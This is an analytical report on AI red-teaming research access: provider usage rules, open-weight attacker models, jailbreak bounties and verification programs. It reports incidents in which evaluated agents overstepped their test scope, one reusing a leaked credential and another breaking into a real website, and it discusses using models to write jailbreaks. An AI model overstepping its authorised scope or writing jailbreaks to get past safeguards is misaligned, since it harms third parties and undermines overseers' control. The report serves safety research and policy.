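Others have made the same move as Hugging Face, but not all for the same reason. *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), an article on the French technology site Begeek, presents the views of several security specialists under a headline blaming OpenAI and Anthropic for driving researchers away. Chris Thompson's account matches that headline. Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, complained of inconsistent answers and limits that changed almost daily, including in the programs that relax safeguards for approved users. He said this pushes serious researchers toward downloadable models such as GLM, which they can run locally without approval.

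Paolo Stagno, the chief technology officer of Crowdfense, finds the approval programs patronizing, but his team uses frontier models to understand how existing software works. He prefers local models for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits because he doesn't want a valuable flaw to leak through a cloud service or end up in training data. Looser safeguards would presumably not change that preference. Another researcher, Giuseppe Cali, uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but not to find or exploit flaws. Begeek reports that an anonymous researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that, outside Anthropic's approval program, the tools become almost useless once they detect security work.

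Of the two people who described choosing local models, one blamed the safeguards and the other wanted secrecy. Going by the article's headline, both would count as displaced by the safeguards. Red teamers who hold unfixed jailbreaks have the same reason for secrecy as Stagno, and a survey that asked only whether they use open-weight models would wrongly count those who chose them for secrecy as displaced.

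Companies that sell security products have also started to add open-weight models, partly because commercial ones refuse legitimate work. TechTarget describes a coalition of 15 vendors, founded in July 2026, that proposed a design that lets customers switch AI models when one declines a request. The article also gives better coverage as a reason to use several models. In tests by Palo Alto Networks, no single model found more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. A company could therefore reasonably add an open-weight model even if no closed model ever refused.

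Cost also matters. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) gave lower cost, the ability to run on a company's own hardware, and proven capability at cybersecurity tasks as reasons for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. He also expected the American and Chinese governments to restrict these models. American officials were threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the models.

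Such restrictions could matter to academic red teamers because many of the models that will write jailbreaks are Chinese, including Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek. A group could keep the copies it has already downloaded but might not be able to get newer versions. If closed providers' rules did push researchers toward these models, the researchers would have fewer models left to use.

### How to settle the question

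A survey could ask researchers for the reasons that papers leave out. It would need to include people who used closed attackers, people who used open-weight ones, and people who dropped a project before publishing. The 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed would be a convenient place to start looking for the first two groups, but organizers would have to find the third through laboratories, conferences or mailing lists. Answers would have to be anonymous, since an honest answer might amount to admitting a breach of contract.

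The questions should follow the order of events, as in the Hugging Face case. They should ask which models the group considered, which it tried, exactly what happened, and whether anyone read the provider's terms before the choice or only afterward. The survey could then randomly give half the respondents the imaginary offer of permission without a change in the model, and the other half the offer of a compliant model without permission. Comparing how many in each half say they would switch would help estimate whether the contract or the refusals matter more, although people don't always do what they say they would.

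Comparing red-teaming papers from before and after a policy change would show whether researchers changed the models they used. OpenAI's revision of October 29, 2025, is the most useful one to study because it both removed a research exception and added the ban on "unsolicited safety testing." Researchers could record the attacker and judge in every red-teaming paper from about a year before the revision to about a year after.

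A simple fall in closed attackers wouldn't be enough, because open-weight models also improved over that time. The judge offers a partial control. The terms mostly concern writing attacks and testing safeguards, so they should discourage a closed judge less than a closed attacker, while cheaper or more reproducible open-weight models would attract groups for both roles. If *a* is the share of papers with a closed attacker and *j* the share with a closed judge, the estimate is

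$$D=(a_{\text{after}}-a_{\text{before}})-(j_{\text{after}}-j_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed attackers fell from 40% to 25% of papers and closed judges from 60% to 55%. Then *D* is −15 − (−5), or −10 percentage points. This difference could still reflect refusals, which affect attackers more than judges, or a growing trend of researchers training their own attackers. Researchers could exclude papers that train their attackers, and could send one fixed set of attack-writing requests to each closed model available during the period to see whether refusals had become more common.

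If the contract is responsible, OpenAI's models should show a larger drop than Google's, because Google's prohibited-use policy dates from December 2024 and kept its possible scientific exception.

The comparison would also need many papers. With 76 in each period, a fall from 40% to 25% has a margin of error of about 15 points at the 95% confidence level, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 300 in each period, the margin shrinks to about 7 points. Researchers would also have to sort the papers by when the experiments ran, not by publication date. For example, Hagendorff and colleagues published their study in *Nature Communications* in 2026 but had posted it online in August 2025, two months before OpenAI changed its policy.

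## How well open models replace closed ones as attackers

Even if a survey showed that providers' rules had pushed many groups to open-weight attackers, the harm to research would depend on how much worse those attackers are than closed models at finding jailbreaks. If the difference is small, the rules are mostly an inconvenience to researchers, but if it is large, published tests that use them make commercial models look safer than they are.

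The main comparisons of open-weight and closed models measure skills other than writing jailbreaks, such as hacking and coding. They are still useful because a more capable model usually makes a better attacker.

### How far open-weight models lag

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open and closed models in mid-2026. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network, a task it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

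Other groups have made similar estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 in July. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks the lag in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August.

| Source | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
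|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacking a simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cybersecurity tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
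| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI found that open models have a longer lag behind closed ones in general ability than in cybersecurity, while Epoch AI's figures show the opposite. The lag in one skill is therefore a poor guide to the lag in another, and the lag in writing jailbreaks could be shorter or longer than any of those measured.

GLM-5.3 roughly matched two closed models at finding vulnerabilities but trailed them at exploiting them. According to Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3*, the model scored 84.5 on CyberGym, which tests finding known vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Fable 5 and 83.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests turning a vulnerability into a working attack, it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but below Fable 5's 78.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.5.

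Z.ai compiled these results itself, but outside tests give some reason to trust them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. In October the security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which would be a problem for an attacker model that has to follow an experimental plan.

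Closed models have improved since then. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in October that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. They warned that some scores come from only a few tests. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The lag may therefore be longer now than the October estimate.

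### From hacking to writing jailbreaks

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results. The closest evidence on jailbreaks is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which found that more capable attackers succeed more often and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated more strongly with an attacker's knowledge of social sciences than with its knowledge of science and mathematics, which is another reason not to use cybersecurity results to predict jailbreaking ability.

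All the attackers in that study were open-weight models, and closed models served only as targets. The study therefore shows that an attacker's ability matters, but not how much a group loses by giving up closed attackers. Hagendorff and colleagues came closer to comparing the two directly, because their closed and open-weight attackers faced the same targets and requests. But they tested only two attackers of each kind, so one model's quirks could easily outweigh any general difference.

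The published lag could also overstate or understate a university group's disadvantage. It could overstate the disadvantage because government testers can use closed models in a form that ordinary customers can't. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, they ran the American closed models with system-level safeguards switched off. On the 32-step simulated network, the best of those models reached step 28.5 on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3 and step 11 for GLM-5.2. A customer whose requests hit the safeguards might get less from the same closed models.

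The lag between open and closed models could understate the disadvantage of using an open attacker, because the best open-weight model may refuse to write jailbreaks. Rahman and colleagues used Qwen-3 because most of the other models they tried refused. Researchers were already using the Qwen-3 family in August 2025, and one of the targets was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, so the attacker was at least eight months older than the target. If Qwen-3 was 6 to 10 months behind the closed models of its time, as leading open-weight models were in AISI's 2025 tests, it was 14 to 18 months behind GPT-5.5. This estimate is rough because it applies a lag measured on cybersecurity tasks to writing jailbreaks, but it is two to four times the lag that AISI reported in 2026.

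GLM-5.3 might refuse less often when used as an attacker. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that attackers could get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attempts failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and meant this as a warning. Weak safeguards probably mean fewer refusals for a red-teaming group, but the tests were about cyberattacks, so GLM-5.3 might still decline to write jailbreaks.

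### How a weak attacker makes a target look safe

A successful jailbreak proves that the target has a flaw, even if the attacker model is weak. A failed attack could mean that the target is robust or that the attacker was too weak to find a flaw, and the attack success rate doesn't distinguish the two. The loss in attack quality from using an open-weight model therefore mainly affects studies that claim a target is robust.

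Testing with a weak attacker can understate both how vulnerable models are and how much they differ. In an invented example, a weak attacker succeeds at least once on 4 of 200 behaviors with one company's model and on 5 of 200 with another's, so the two models look about equally safe. A stronger attacker might succeed on 30 behaviors with the first model and 90 with the second.

Running more attempts with the same attacker would not show how well a better one would do, and could make readers too confident. If an attacker fails in all 4,000 attempts, and the attempts are independent, the group can be 95% sure that its chance of success is below about 0.075% per attempt. That limit applies only to the attacker they tested, although a paper's abstract may well report it as a fact about the target.

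The distortion can also create a false trend. A group might keep the same downloaded attacker for two years so that its results stay comparable, while each new target is more capable than the last. Once the targets become more capable than the attacker, success rates would fall steeply, which would look like rapid progress on safety even if the companies had not changed their safeguards. The group can guard against this by testing each new target with both the old attacker and a current one.

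The lag is the biggest problem for attacks on the newest commercial models, which are the ones the public most wants tested. An open-weight attacker that trails the closed frontier by half a year is weaker than those models at release. It is much better matched to last year's closed models or to other open-weight models, so a group that studies attack methods on a downloaded target probably loses little by using an open-weight attacker.

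*AMT-X* warns that closed attackers can give misleading results in the same way if they refuse or if filters suppress their output. A group that reports a low success rate should therefore say which attacker it used, how often the attacker refused, and how well it performed on a target with known weaknesses.

### Whether more attempts can make up the difference

Open-weight models are cheaper to run, so a group could try to make up for a weaker attacker with more attempts. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per run on the simulated network. At advertised prices, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed.

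AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures slightly overstate the cheaper models' advantage because they exclude tasks that only the more expensive model could solve reliably.

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 20 attempts about 64% of the time. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 1% chance needs about 102 attempts to match that rate. Over 200 behaviors, the weaker attacker needs 20,400 attempts, compared with 4,000 for the stronger one.

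The cheaper attacker may not save money, because every attempt also goes to the target. If each call uses 2,000 tokens, the target is a closed model priced like Opus, and AISI's average cost per token applies, the stronger closed attacker and its target would each cost about $7. V4-Pro would cost about 50 cents as the attacker, but it would need five times as many attempts, which would raise the target's bill to about $35. The real sums would be larger, because short requests usually cost more per token than long agent runs, which can reuse earlier text at a discount, but they would still be small for most laboratories. The extra traffic may matter more than the money, since the target's provider would see five times as many suspicious requests.

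Extra attempts also help only if the weaker attacker has some chance of success. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If jailbreak writing has similar limits, a weak attacker would fail on the hardest behaviors however many times it tried. A group could check by plotting success against the number of attempts. A curve that flattens early suggests a limit, although it can't show whether the attacker or the target causes it.

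### Whether strong open-weight models will stay available

GLM-5.3 was briefly a closed model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that on August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a tiered rollout in which Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners.

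Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, and they are on Hugging Face, whose own security team turned to the model when closed models blocked its work. The model card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. A group that has a copy can keep using it whatever Z.ai decides later.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the AI governance organization Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, Z.ai was the first Chinese lab to publicly cite safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights. If its next model is more capable, Z.ai could delay longer or not release the weights at all, and researchers would then have to apply for access much as they do with American companies. Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

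Size is a more immediate obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte each the weights alone would need about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a single GPU holds. Compressed versions exist, but they may perform worse, and many university groups would end up renting the model from a hosting company. The company has its own terms in addition to the model's license, can see the requests, and can withdraw the service. The group can still change hosts, but it loses some of the privacy and control that made an open-weight attacker attractive.

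### A comparison that would measure the loss

Researchers could measure how well open-weight models replace closed ones as attackers by giving both the same targets, behaviors, instructions, number of attempts and judge. They would test each attacker as released, then again with its refusals and filters removed or relaxed. Comparing a closed model's two results would show how much its safeguards reduce its performance as an attacker. Comparing the closed and open-weight models without safeguards would show the difference in ability.

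The experiment would need several open and several closed attackers, so that one unusual model could not decide the result. It should also include targets older and newer than the attackers, because the loss from using open attackers probably depends on whether the attacker or the target is more capable. The researchers would need permission from the makers of the closed models to relax the safeguards and to attack any closed targets.

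A simple difference in success rates would miss part of the loss, since different attackers find different flaws. Let *C* be the set of behaviors on which the closed attacker succeeds at least once, and *O* the same for the open-weight attacker. The share of known weaknesses that a group would miss by using only the open-weight attacker is

$$M=\frac{|C\setminus O|}{|C\cup O|}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the closed attacker succeeds on 110 of 200 behaviors and the open-weight one on 90, with 75 in common. The success rates differ by only 10 percentage points, but the closed attacker alone found 35 of the 125 weaknesses that at least one attacker found, so *M* is 28%. The open-weight attacker alone found 15, which a group with only the closed model would miss. If the two attackers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would arise by chance less than 1%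 of the time.

UK AISI and CAISI are well placed to run this comparison because they already test closed models with system-level safeguards disabled. They would need to repeat it every few months, because an outdated value of *M* could mislead readers as badly as an outdated attacker. AISI estimates that the cybersecurity lag shrank by about three months between 2025 and mid-2026.

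## Whether existing access programs cover jailbreak writing

UK AISI and CAISI can test closed models with the safeguards off because the companies cooperate with them. A university group has to apply to an access program. OpenAI and Anthropic run several, which variously offer money for API calls, looser safeguards for approved users, permission to attack the company's own model, or evaluator access under a contract. None has a stated provision for using a closed model to write jailbreaks for another model, so the group has to work out whether any of them covers its project.

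### Research credits

OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* describes grants of up to $1,000 in API credits, which last 12 months and can be used on any publicly available model. Applicants need an affiliation with a university or other research organization, and nonprofits that do research can also apply. But lack of money rarely stops a small jailbreak study. At the rates AISI paid for Opus, the 12,000 calls in the earlier example would cost about $20 if each used 2,000 tokens. Even at ten times that price, a full grant would cover the experiment nearly five times.

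OpenAI's listed research interests for the program include misuse, "red teaming" approaches that might help developers, and the worst-case behavior of models under adversarial inputs. On the same page, OpenAI reminds applicants that they must still follow its usage policies. A group could therefore win a grant for work that the policies forbid.

The group would risk its account by treating the grant as permission for its tests. It could reasonably argue that the grant makes its testing solicited, and so outside the ban on "unsolicited safety testing", because OpenAI asked for red-teaming proposals, read this one and funded it. But OpenAI's reviewers check whether a proposal fits the program's priorities and whether the applicant is genuine, and neither check amounts to permission. The separate ban on "circumventing our safeguards" has no exception for solicited work. A cautious group would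 describe its jailbreak tests in the application and ask for written confirmation that it may run them.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, as Anthropic described it in 2025, gave free credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but no access to nonpublic models. A jailbreak study would fit this program best. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, staff received thousands of applications a month and reviewed them on the first Monday of each month. Participants almost certainly have no exemptions, because the help center's answer about exemptions for this program opens with the same wording as its answer for the AI for Science program, whose participants have none.

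The AI for Science program offers more money, up to $20,000 over six months according to its help page. Anthropic has also announced up to $50,000 per project for any researcher. The program concentrates on biology and the life sciences, although its list of fields includes computer science. Anthropic does not reply individually to unsuccessful applicants, so a group that asks about jailbreaking in its application might never get an answer.

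Credits don't change the contract, the refusals, the classifiers or the penalties in any of the four variants. They do pay for variant (c), attacking a downloaded model, which the providers' terms probably allow anyway.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Some programs change how the safeguards treat approved users. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company reorganized on October 6, 2026, from a single level of access into three tiers.

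| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

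All three tiers include recent Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models. Approved users may still encounter some refusals and blocks. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A university can apply as an organization, but the higher tiers are a poor fit. For Red Team Access, Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house red teams, security firms, smaller testing firms and government red teams. A university laboratory most resembles an in-house team, which must prove that its organization has a security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid bug bounty at least 12 months old. The university's IT department might have such proof, but a professor who studies language models probably doesn't. The organization must also attest that it does background checks, restricts outbound network traffic and uses devices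 it controls, which would exclude a student working on a personal laptop.

Individual researchers can get Defense Access with a government photo ID and, in some cases, a live selfie. Defense Access accepts API keys (password-like strings that a program sends with each request) only until December 15, 2026, and only if they expire within seven days. Red Team and Specialized Access already require users to turn API keys off. A group whose red-teaming script relies on a key would have to change how the script signs in.

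Participants in the program must accept data retention unless their organization already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, so the confidentiality problem remains for most groups. The program also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, which could help a group running a legitimate benchmark.

By default, verification covers only internal use, which means work on the organization's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal. Work for customers needs separate approval, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. A university gateway that serves several laboratories might not count as internal use, depending on whether the laboratories belong to the same organization.

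These conditions can drive people away before the program makes any decision about them, including people it would have approved. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes being blocked after asking Claude to look for security problems in a product. The developer objected to the wait, the data retention and the request for an ID, and fixed the problem with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on a European host instead. The developer doesn't mention having applied, so the case isn't evidence of how Anthropic decides on applications.

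### Whether "red teaming" reaches AI models

The Red Team tier lists "red teaming", probably in the older computer-security sense. Anthropic asks applicants for penetration-testing certificates, credits for published software vulnerabilities, or redacted test reports. Someone with authority over "the systems" must authorize each test in advance. The description doesn't mention jailbreaks or language models.

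A group could still argue that an AI agent is a software system. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a customer's files, most security professionals would call that a security flaw, and testing one's own agent for it looks like ordinary authorized testing. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or writes harassment, because nobody has broken into anything. The program most likely covers attacks on an agent the group operates, but not most of the behaviors in a test like HarmBench.

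A generous reading would still leave two obstacles. First, Anthropic states that "Our Usage Policy still applies in full", so the bans on jailbreaking Claude, circumventing other platforms' guardrails and training on outputs remain. Second, verification adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, and the biology classifiers stay on in every tier. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, but its name and purpose suggest that it is for biologists, and a group would need to qualify for both programs.

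Removing blocks in one subject but not another could also distort the results. Suppose a group tests 200 behaviors, 50 in cybersecurity, 50 in biology and 100 in other subjects, and the attacker would succeed on 30% of each set, or 60 in total, if nothing blocked it. If verification clears the cybersecurity requests but the classifiers block every biology request, the group records 45 successes, or 22.5%, and the target appears perfectly safe on biology. A reader told only that the group had "verified access" might not suspect the blocks.

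Anthropic runs the same verification for customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry or Google Cloud, and they have to link their cloud accounts before applying.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's equivalent, called Daybreak Access or Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for verified defensive work, and Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which requires a paid plan, identity verification and a physical security key. Red is for approved business and enterprise organizations, although some individuals have it as an exception.

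The tier determines which models a researcher can use. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their standard safeguards. Red reduces refusals on both Astra models and gives access to specialized models such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. An independent researcher who wants to use OpenAI's strongest public model as an attacker therefore still faces its standard safeguards, even for cybersecurity tests.

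Daybreak's rule on targets suits red teamers better than Anthropic's internal-use limit because users may test systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test. Variant (c) fits that wording if a downloaded model counts as a system, and variant (b) fits if the target's maker has agreed. But the usage policies still apply, and Daybreak, like Anthropic's program, is for cybersecurity. OpenAI also excludes customers and other outside users.

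Daybreak lets users choose standard safeguards or reduced refusals for each request in OpenAI's Responses API. A group could send the same cybersecurity prompts under both settings and measure how much the safeguards weaken the attacker. This is half of the comparison needed to judge how well open-weight models replace closed ones.

Approved users can still lose access. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but did not promise approval. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions. Even users with Red access may encounter system blocks and model refusals.

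### Bounties for jailbreaks

Jailbreak bounties are the only programs that openly invite people to do what the usage policies otherwise forbid. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that gets answers to all five of the program's biology safety questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after July 27, 2026. People can apply at any time, but OpenAI selects the participants.

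Anthropic (2025) ran a similar invitation-only program through HackerOne, which offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of classifiers it had not yet released. The classifiers protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the program ended, participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, the index of its help pages on the subject, still listed a Model Safety Bug Bounty Program in November 2026.

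Some AI companies' bounties don't cover jailbreaks, so researchers have to check the scope before they join. Anthropic's security bounty on HackerOne covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and excludes jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also excludes red teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Neither gives researchers permission to jailbreak Claude, even if they report the jailbreak through the official process.

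A bounty permits attacks on the target model but does not change the terms of use for the model that writes them. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which companies can use for their programs, the sponsor exempts good-faith research on its own AI systems from conflicting terms but cannot authorize research on anyone else's. For example, a bounty that Anthropic sponsors on Claude would not permit a group to use Claude to write jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

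Bounties also reward a different result from the one a scientist usually wants. They pay for a universal jailbreak but not for the failed attempts before it. To calculate an attack success rate, a group needs to record every attempt, including the failures, and publish them. OpenAI's bounty puts all prompts, completions, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), so a graduate student could win $50,000 and be unable to use the work in a thesis.

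Some competitions include models from several companies. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, runs the Arena, a platform where people compete to bypass models' guardrails. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a contest in October. Competitors tried to hijack AI agents through instructions hidden in material the agents would read. A group could test several makers' models there without negotiating with each maker, which solves the part of variant (b) that concerns the target model.

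The Arena is less suitable for an attacker model that runs unattended. Its rules require a human participant to drive each agent under test, and organizers bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. The models on the public Arena have their guardrails on. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with unguarded models, but participants must be vetted and sign NDAs.

### Evaluators under contract

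Contracted evaluators get access much closer to what a red-teaming group would want. Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and the nonprofit evaluator METR among the organizations that have tested its models. It reserves nonpublic models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships" and does not offer them through its credit programs.

The closest precedent for using a closed model as an attacker comes from ordinary security work. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's defenses. This resembles variant (a), since one company's terms govern both the attacker and the target. OpenAI can evidently permit outsiders to do this when it wants the results. However, the target is OpenAI's platforms, and the researchers work alongside its staff.

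Two incidents in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described on August 4, show why providers are cautious about reducing safeguards even for experienced testers. UK AISI had turned off cybersecurity classifiers and given the tested agents internet access so that they could work more like real attackers. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol, which had reused a leaked credential and registered accounts with outside services. AISI thinks one possible cause is that it had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The test began on July 25, and AISI detected the activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour.

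In the other incident, a misconfiguration at the security firm Irregular gave its agents internet access they weren't supposed to have. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified the people affected. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it decides on requests for lowered safeguards or internet access. It also planned to set expectations for monitoring and for when to stop a test.

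Such rules will probably make it harder for a university to get lowered safeguards, since a government institute and a specialist firm both lost control of their tests. But most jailbreak experiments carry less of this risk. An attacker model that only writes text, which a script passes to the target, needs neither tools nor open internet access. A provider could offer lowered safeguards on the condition that the model has neither. The remaining danger is that someone steals or publishes the jailbreaks.

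Governments can restrict evaluator access too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covers a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. All three models were released on September 22. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly's outlet by publication. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not lose all access to new OpenAI models. Still, if a government institute's access can be delayed, a foreign university has little reason to expect secure access.

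### The four variants and the remaining gap

Suppose a group joins OpenAI's bio bounty and wants Claude Fable 5.1 to write its jailbreak attempts against GPT-5.6, an example of variant (b). OpenAI's invitation covers the attack on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's ban on circumventing other services' guardrails still applies to the group's use of Claude, and Anthropic's biology classifiers may block the requests. Cybersecurity verification would not change the ban or the classifiers. If the group succeeds, its NDA with OpenAI covers the jailbreak and the findings.

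| Type of program | (a) Target from the same maker | (b) Target from another company | (c) Open-weight target on own machines | (d) Training an attacker on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research credits | Money only | Money only | Money only | Money only |
| Cybersecurity verification | No permission to jailbreak the provider's model | Fewer cybersecurity blocks, same contract | Fewer cybersecurity blocks on work the contract probably allows | No permission to train |
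| Jailbreak bounty | Permission within the bounty's rules | Permission from the target's maker only | No use | No permission to train |
| Contracted evaluation | Possible by negotiation | Possible if both makers agree | Possible by negotiation | Possible by negotiation |

Variant (c) is the easiest to fix, because the contract probably allows it and no other company has an interest in the target. A provider would mainly have to state that it is allowed and stop its automated systems from penalizing the traffic. In variant (b), the attacker model's maker would be helping someone attack a competitor's product, and the competitor might suspect its motives. Permission from the target's maker would ease that problem, but no program asks for it in a form that covers jailbreaks.

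### Terms that a workable program would need

A program for attacker models would have to define its scope by target. The provider could allow open-weight targets by default, its own models under an agreed test plan, and another company's model once the research group shows that company's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic already require authorization from whoever controls the system in a penetration test, so the consent requirement would extend an existing rule. The provider could grant permission to train an attacker on the outputs separately, on the condition that the group keeps the weights private.

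The exemption should be in writing and name the clauses it lifts. For Anthropic, these are the bans on bypassing Claude's guardrails, circumventing other services' guardrails and, for some groups, training with outputs. For OpenAI, they are the bans on "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". A general statement of support for safety research would leave the researcher unsure what is allowed. Both companies already make individual exceptions, but the only contracts Anthropic mentions that tailor its policy are with certain government customers.

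Permission is of little use if the model won't do the work, so the provider would need to adjust its classifiers for every subject in the approved test plan, including biology and fraud. It might also have to supply a version of the model that refuses less, as OpenAI does for security professionals with its Cyber models. This is the most demanding term and the one a provider is most likely to reject, because a leaked login would then be much more useful to an attacker.

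The group also needs protection from automated bans. Anthropic assigns verified access to a particular workspace and OpenAI to a particular project, so both can already treat one part of an account differently from the rest. A group could declare its 12,000 calls, dates and list of behaviors in advance. The provider would have a person review any flags from that workspace or project before suspending anyone, and could return to its normal rules if the traffic went far beyond the plan.

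For others to be able to repeat a study's results, the provider would have to keep the same version of the model and its safeguards available during the study and for some time afterward. Existing programs change too quickly for this. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than a year after it released GPT-5.5. The provider should also state in every response which safeguards were active.

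Anthropic has set a good precedent for freedom to publish. In a pilot project, three outside research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR analyzed about 250,000 conversations with Claude through a system that hid the raw text. Under the contract, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy, and information that could help people violate its policies. The groups could publish findings "even if they are inconvenient for Anthropic", as Anthropic put it.

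Jailbreak researchers would need a narrower version of that last right of review, because working jailbreaks are the kind of information that helps people violate policies. A fair rule might let the provider delay publication of a jailbreak's text for a fixed period, such as 90 days, but always let the group publish success rates and measurement methods. Such a contract would also limit the favoritism that Longpre and colleagues feared, since a company that can't suppress bad results gains less by choosing friendly researchers.

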